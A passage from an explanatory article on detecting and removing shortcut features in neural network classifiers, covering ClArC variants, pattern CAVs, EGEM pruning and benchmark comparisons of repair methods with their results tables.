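The first test of A-ClArC used the colored digits from the SpRAy trial. When the researchers colored every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%, which is chance level. They then trained the networks further with 20% of each digit's images colored. After this, all the networks were almost as accurate on the fully colored test set as on the ordinary one.

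On ImageNet, how much A-ClArC helped depended on the artifact. The researchers retrained VGG-16 on 100 classes while pasting one artifact into images of all classes, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training on unmodified images. They then pasted the artifact into every validation image. A-ClArC clearly helped with the Chinese characters from the "carton" class and the cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle". With the puzzle pattern, the comparison model's accuracy fell sharply, while the A-ClArC model reached about 50%. A-ClArC helped slightly with the mannequin heads from "stole" and hardly at all with the watermark from "garbage truck", because the watermark had barely affected either model's accuracy. Even so, the heatmaps for garbage trucks showed less relevance on the watermark after A-ClArC. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly fall for any artifact.

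P-ClArC also made the digit networks more accurate on colored images, though the color still affected them somewhat. When the researchers replaced the CAV with a random direction, accuracy dropped far below that of the uncorrected networks, so the gain depended on the estimated direction.

### Choosing the layer

The best layer for the correction depended on how complex the artifact was. Anders and colleagues tried A-ClArC at the input and at layers 4 and 10 of VGG-16. The jigsaw pattern, which covers the same pixels in every picture, was easiest to remove at the input. Mannequin heads vary in position and pose, and layer 10 worked best for them. Deeper layers respond similarly to an object wherever it appears, so a single direction can represent it.

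The choice of layer can also change what the correction removes. The "stole" pictures with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the examples with and without the artifact differed in more than their corners. Applied at layer 4, P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the corners, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, which the model was supposed to recognize.

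### Tests that add the CAV itself

Because artifacts such as mannequin heads and shirt collars are hard to paste into thousands of photographs, Anders and colleagues "poisoned" the test data for them by adding the CAV to the activations. They then checked whether P-ClArC restored the original outputs. The table shows the average outputs for three datasets. The ImageNet outputs are scores scaled so that each image's largest absolute score is 1, and the others are probabilities.

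| Dataset and layer | Output | Original data | CAV added | After P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, layer 4 | True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019, layer 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| | "Melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| ISIC 2019, input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | "Melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Adience, layer 10 | "Female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
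| | "Male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

These recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because the test only checks the direction the CAV captures. Adding any multiple of $v$ to $x$ leaves $h(x)$ unchanged, even if $v$ doesn't represent the artifact. The bad estimate $v=(0.6,0.8)$ from the example above would pass this test, but using it would leave the real artifact in place.

In the ISIC 2019 skin lesion dataset, colorful band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi, which are benign, so a model that relies on them could miss a cancer with a band-aid next to it. A CAV for the band-aids should raise the probability of "melanocytic nevus", but the CAV at the input layer lowered it to zero, so it did not represent the shortcut. P-ClArC still restored most of the lost probability for the true class.

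Anders and colleagues made heatmaps of the CAV classifier to see which parts of an image it treated as the artifact. For the band-aids, the heatmaps were diffuse at layer 4, and the correction sometimes reduced the relevance of the nevus too. At layer 10, they marked the band-aids precisely, and the corrected model gave more weight to the nevus. The heatmaps covered a few example images, and the researchers measured the probabilities on the training set because the official test set had no labels.

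P-ClArC worked less well on Adience, a collection of face photographs labeled by gender. The classifier was 94% accurate but used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The researchers estimated the CAV from pictures of men, since few women in the dataset wore collars. P-ClArC then overcorrected, lowering the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.40. The CAV had apparently also captured uncovered ears, which often appear with collars. On pictures of women, it often failed to suppress real collars, and in one case it treated long hair as a collar. Following the rule that all examples should come from one class may therefore produce a CAV that does not fit other classes.

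On the original photographs, the layer 10 correction fixed 8.4% of the wrong answers for men and 3.1% of those for women, but it turned 0.4% of the right answers for men and 0.9% of those for women wrong. Overall accuracy fell because right answers were far more common. P-ClArC without retraining also doesn't let the model learn better features. Anders and colleagues think its main strength is that it gives a fairer estimate of how well a model performs without the artifact.

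### Pattern CAVs: a better estimate of the direction

A linear classifier is a poor tool for finding the artifact's direction, because it is trained to separate two sets of examples. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Navigating Neural Space* that the direction that best separates the sets can differ from the artifact's direction. Suppose the artifact shifts every example that contains it by $(1,0)$, and unrelated differences between images scatter the examples widely along $(1,1)$. The classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by computing $x_1-x_2$, which cancels the scatter. Its weights then point along $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees away from the artifact's direction. Projecting out $(1,-1)$ changes the artifact's shift from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ instead of removing it.

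Pahde and colleagues proposed the pattern CAV, which uses the covariance between the activations $a$ and the artifact labels $t$:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[a,t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

With labels of 0 and 1, this is the mean of the artifact examples minus the mean of the clean ones. The scatter averages out, so the example gives the correct direction, $(1,0)$. Dividing the result by its length makes it usable in the projection. Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether an image contains the artifact, because they are trained to separate the two sets.

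*From Hope to Safety*, by Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), tested how closely concept activation vectors (CAVs) match an artifact's effect on VGG-16 by adding known artifacts to images and recording how the activations changed. The cosine similarity between the CAV and the average change in activations was above 0.9 for pattern CAVs and below 0.6 for CAVs from classifiers and regressions. On the same three datasets, heatmaps of the different CAVs looked equally good. This weakens the heatmap check that Anders and colleagues relied on, since a CAV's heatmap can highlight the right pixels even when the CAV points in the wrong direction.

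### RR-ClArC: penalizing sensitivity to the artifact

Dreyer and colleagues also addressed two faults in the original ClArC methods. A-ClArC shows the model examples in which the artifact is uninformative, but nothing forces the model to ignore it completely. Both methods also apply to all classes at once, although a feature can be an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another. Their alternative, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), applies the idea of RRR inside the network. It retrains the later layers $f$ with a penalty on their sensitivity to the artifact's direction:

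$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here the gradient is taken with respect to activations instead of pixels, and its product with $v$ is the rate at which the output changes along the artifact's direction. The penalty is the square of this product. For the score $2x_1+x_2$, the gradient is $(2,1)$. With $v=(1,0)$, the penalty is $2^2=4$, and it vanishes only when the weight on $x_1$ is zero. With the bad estimate $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the penalty is also 4, but it vanishes for the weights $(-4,3)$, which make the artifact count against class A. RR-ClArC therefore depends on a good CAV as much as the projection does. To correct only some classes, developers apply the penalty only to those classes' outputs.

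Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, using pattern CAVs throughout. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, embedded a barely visible message in the pixel values of skin lesion images from one class, and put a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish. The fourth confounder was already present in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on images with the confounder.

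| Method | X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| RRR | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

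Here the confounder was in the images, so the test did not depend on the CAV being right. RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images with the confounder for all four datasets, and also with two other networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. RRR did not help with the brightened X-rays, because a mask for brightness has to cover the whole image. P-ClArC was erratic, and on the skin lesions it cut EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC also lowered it, but only to 78.7%.

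A-ClArC and P-ClArC made VGG-16 worse at recognizing objects that resemble a timestamp, such as digital clocks. RR-ClArC avoided this loss of accuracy when its penalty applied only to the class "tench".

Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to test whether better CAVs lead to better corrections. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a ResNet-18, which was 54% accurate when every test image had the timestamp. Correcting the network with a classifier's CAV raised this to 59%, and using a pattern CAV raised it to 73%. But the pattern CAV lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the classifier's CAV lowered it to 82%. For the real band-aids, no CAV changed the network's accuracy of 79%, probably because the network hardly relied on them.

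### Reactive ClArC: correcting only when necessary

P-ClArC can do so much damage because it changes every input and assumes that clean inputs do not vary along $v$. In the two-feature example, suppose a legitimate feature also raises $x_1$, so that a clean class A input lies at $(2,-1)$. The model classifies it correctly with a score of 3, but the projection lowers the score to $-1$. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) reports such overlap between legitimate features and artifact directions in real networks. In a skin lesion classifier, pale skin and white patches activated the CAV for light reflections.

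Reactive ClArC runs the model once without correction and applies the projection only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the model predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a separate detector finds the artifact, or both. On ISIC 2019, using P-ClArC to correct for band-aids, skin markers and reflections together reduced the clean accuracy of three networks from 79.5–85.3% to 51.5–63.8%. Reactive ClArC with both conditions kept it at 79.2–84.4%.

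A correction that seldom takes effect can easily preserve accuracy on clean images, so accuracy on images with the artifact matters as much. When Bareeva and colleagues put a reflection on every test image, VGG-16 scored 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC, 47.7% with the predicted class as the only condition, and only 27.4% with both conditions. The conditions can miss cases that need correction, so developers have to balance damage to clean inputs against artifacts left uncorrected.

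### Removing features instead of a single direction

Language models also learn shortcuts, and researchers have removed some of them without estimating a CAV. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues (2024), introduced SHIFT, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This additional network breaks activations down into many features that people can interpret. In a classifier of people's professions, the researchers switched off 55 features they judged irrelevant to the task, which almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) also improved biased classifiers built on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, by switching off such features.

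After any correction inside a network, the artifact can still affect the output by another route. Bareeva and colleagues found that suppressing one direction did not always eliminate the artifact's relevance. To avoid this, *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) presents DictXAI, a method for removing the artifact before the image reaches the model. DictXAI rewrites each input as a weighted sum of elements from a fixed dictionary, such as short strokes or edges, plus a remainder for whatever the dictionary misses. It then attributes the model's decision to these elements, and developers delete the ones that make up the artifact. If the artifact is no longer in the input, no part of the network can use it, but this requires a dictionary that separates the artifact from legitimate content.

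## Testing whether the shortcut was found and removed

Most repairs require someone to already suspect a particular confounder. Researchers who found shortcuts with heatmaps also had images containing the confounder, such as the tagged horse photos. A developer who receives a finished model may not suspect the confounder or have images that contain it.

### Planted confounders

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut in that situation. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. They planted one of three confounders (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then added the confounder to clean images that the network had assigned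 to other classes, and counted how often the answer switched to the confounded class. They classified networks that switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut models. Normal models switched less than 10% of the time for every confounder.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Four gradient-based methods produced heatmaps. TCAV uses concept activation vectors to measure how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image.

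The researchers scored the heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the tag. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
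| Normal model on tagged images, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model did not rely on it as when it did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps for untagged images would not alert a developer to the shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two models. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and a difference between two maps does not identify the missing tag as the cause.

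None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also detected the blur poorly. If the user tested only other concepts, such as parts of the hand, TCAV gave similar results for the shortcut and normal models. Influence functions helped only when the user chose a test image that contained the confounder.

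The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4. Each kind of explanation lowered it to 3, so people became less confident but did not reject the model. In a group the researchers had warned about possible confounders, the median was 2 with TCAV and still 3 with heatmaps or influence functions.

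These results are consistent with the discovery of the airplane padding with SpRAy, because the images in that analysis contained the padding. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown confounders.

### Coughs in happy speech

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a confounder by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. They then trained a network on the collection to recognize four emotions. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings.

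Like LIME, the explainer altered the input thousands of times and fitted a model to the resulting scores. It altered the recording by silencing random stretches, and its model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The explanation consisted of the tenths of a second that most influenced the forest's predictions, and it located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92.

The random forest was the only explainer tried on the coughs. In five other tasks, such as finding a spoken word or a kick drum, it did better than a linear model similar to LIME and a version of SHAP, another common explanation method. A popular test of explanations, which removes the parts marked as important and measures how far the score falls, gave a misleading result on the drum recordings. It ranked SHAP first, although SHAP was the worst at locating the drum.

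Bolaños and colleagues argue that such explanations would reveal the coughs to a developer who did not know about them, but they did not test this with listeners. In their example, a network trained on the original speech also gave some importance to an added cough, much as the normal X-ray models' heatmaps highlighted the tag.

### Shortcuts that pass inspection

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses the case where inspection has failed to reveal the shortcut. A user receives a model from someone else and has a small set of images without the confounder. The model's predictions and explanations for these images look right, so the user has not identified a shortcut that RRR or ClArC could correct.

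Their remedy, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), weakens whatever the clean images do not use. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron by

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the neuron's mean squared activation on the clean images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda=1$, a neuron with a mean square of 9 keeps 90% of its activation. A neuron that responds only to a copyright tag has a mean square of zero, so EGEM switches it off. But a neuron for a rare, legitimate feature, with a mean square of 0.25, keeps only 20%.

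A single neuron can respond to both the horse and the tag, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same rule to the principal components of the clean activations. These are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, from most to least. PCA-EGEM weakens the directions along which the activations for clean images hardly vary.

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions with up to 700 clean images per class. In a digit classifier with a planted mark, adding the mark to every test image cut accuracy by about 30%. Both versions almost eliminated this loss but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. On skin lesions with colored patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on patched images by more than ten points, though the patches still lowered accuracy somewhat. Retraining the whole network on clean images barely reduced its sensitivity to the patches,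 so retraining without a confounder may not stop a model from relying on it. On mountain bikes with a gray frame, no method helped, possibly because the frame had little effect to begin with.

The user can measure how much pruning lowers accuracy on clean images but not how much it raises accuracy on images with the confounder. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 5%, and they suggest a limit between 1% and 5%.

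As the RRR results on skin lesions suggested, a repair that penalizes explanations can also change them while the model's behavior stays the same.

### Five repairs on the same networks

Developers of repair methods usually choose the datasets and competing methods used to test them. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks have often had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the repairs. They add that none of these benchmarks included RR-ClArC or CFKD. In their own comparison, they applied five repairs to the same biased networks.

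The experiments used the five tasks from the 2025 CFKD study, listed here with their confounders: Squares (background brightness), Smiling (a copyright tag), Blond (gender), Camelyon17 (the hospital that supplied the tissue slide) and Follicles (follicle size). Every task except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the usual pairing of label and confounder, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other had the 98% pattern, which left a single minority group of the same size. Follicles kept its natural proportions.

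For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from scratch. The network trained on symmetric Squares scored 100% on the training images, 97.5% on the validation images and 51.1% on a balanced test set. It had memorized the minority examples without learning the intended rule.

Two of the five repairs do not use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes the network has learned the right features but gives the confounder too much weight in its last layer. Developers retrain only that layer on a small dataset with the same number of images from each group.

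Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, while Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Suppose the two majority groups each make up 49% of the data and have a loss of 0.1, while the two minority groups each make up 1% and have a loss of 2. The average loss is only 0.138, but Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2. In practice, it gradually gives more weight to groups with high losses. It also needs strong regularization (a penalty on large parameters, for example), because a large network can memorize eight images.

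The other three repairs were P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. The table gives average group accuracy in percent. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
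| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

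CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine cases, and RR-ClArC in two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, neither improved the network, while the three simpler methods gained about six points each. Worst group accuracy there fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD but rose to 54.9% with RR-ClArC and 75.6% with Group DRO. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's altered tissue images and could not find the fault. They lacked the pathology expertise to judge whether the images were realistic, as many developers would.

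### Group labels from SpRAy

Developers rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps by the model's prediction strategy. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that had only ten, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there. On Blond, where gender was the confounder for hair color, it produced no usable labels because the heatmaps often clustered by background color rather than gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, it picked up a black bar in a few images instead of the difference between hospitals.

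Even the usable labels took considerable work, because automatic clustering almost never succeeded and the researchers had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and outline the clusters by hand. Although they knew which confounder to look for, they still had to try many settings. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters, and some poor-looking heatmaps clustered well.

With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%, while P-ClArC scored 78.3%, slightly more than with the true labels. Labeling errors cannot fully explain these differences, because RR-ClArC's score on symmetric Squares rose from 79.6% to 86.8% even though SpRAy's labels were nearly identical to the true ones.

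### Choosing a model with two validation images

The swings came largely from model selection. For every method except CFKD, the researchers kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a minority group, one changed answer moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

Trying many models makes this worse. Suppose a model classifies 30% of a minority group's images correctly. It has a 9% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%.

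RR-ClArC was especially vulnerable because its results depended heavily on several settings, including the layer and the strength of the penalty. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the selected model scored 57.0%, although another of the top 20 candidates did about as well as the best model with true labels. P-ClArC had a similar problem on Follicles, where the selected model scored 76.6% but the same settings with a pattern CAV would have given 81.1%. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to select a model that scored well by luck.

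### How far to trust the ranking

As in the 2025 study, CFKD's teacher had been trained on data without the planted correlation. The teacher labeled the new images and also determined the feedback accuracy that the researchers used to select the final CFKD model. CFKD therefore benefited twice from unbiased data that the other methods did not have. The other methods had true group labels instead, but only two validation images per minority group.

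In an experiment by Bender and colleagues, CFKD improved models even when the training data contained no planted correlation, which suggests that the teacher does more than remove the known confounder. The researchers infer that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. It may also have passed on ordinary knowledge of the task.

The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and reused training images. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so DFR had almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, it raised average group accuracy by ten points. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since developers normally use it from the start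 of training, not on a finished network.

Bender was the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and both researchers worked on the 2025 CFKD study. Where the two studies overlap, the scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one. DFR's scores differ by as much as 9.4 points. Its score on symmetric Camelyon17 fell from 71.9% in 2025 to 63.2% in 2026, while its score on Follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

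The gains also depend on the network. On Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved a ResNet-18 trained from scratch by 23.4 points. With UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images, the gain was only 2.7 to 4.6 points, partly because the uncorrected versions already scored 67.9% and 70.6%. DFR came within 2.3 points of CFKD on both.

### Checks for developers

A highlighted region in a heatmap can only suggest a shortcut, so developers still need to test whether the model uses it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that an explanation of a language model remains a hypothesis until someone changes the internal state it describes and the output changes as predicted. For an image classifier, developers can add the suspected confounder to clean images from other classes and count how often the answer switches,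 as Adebayo and colleagues did. Repeating the count after the repair shows whether the classifier's behavior has changed, regardless of what the heatmaps look like.

Some confounders, such as a hospital's staining process, are hard to add to an image. To test for these, developers need images from another source, preferably one where the model will be used. Such images can also reveal confounders that nobody suspected, which pasting a known tag onto images cannot do.

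Developers should set aside test images from every group and not use them to choose settings. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 32 points with two images, 5 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. Developers should also compare each group's accuracy before and after the repair. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged to one decimal place, but worst-group accuracy fell by six points.

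When there are too few minority images for reliable validation, a method with few settings is safer. Group DRO never had the highest average in the comparison, but with true labels it improved on the uncorrected network in all nine cases. P-ClArC did too, although it required a search over layers.
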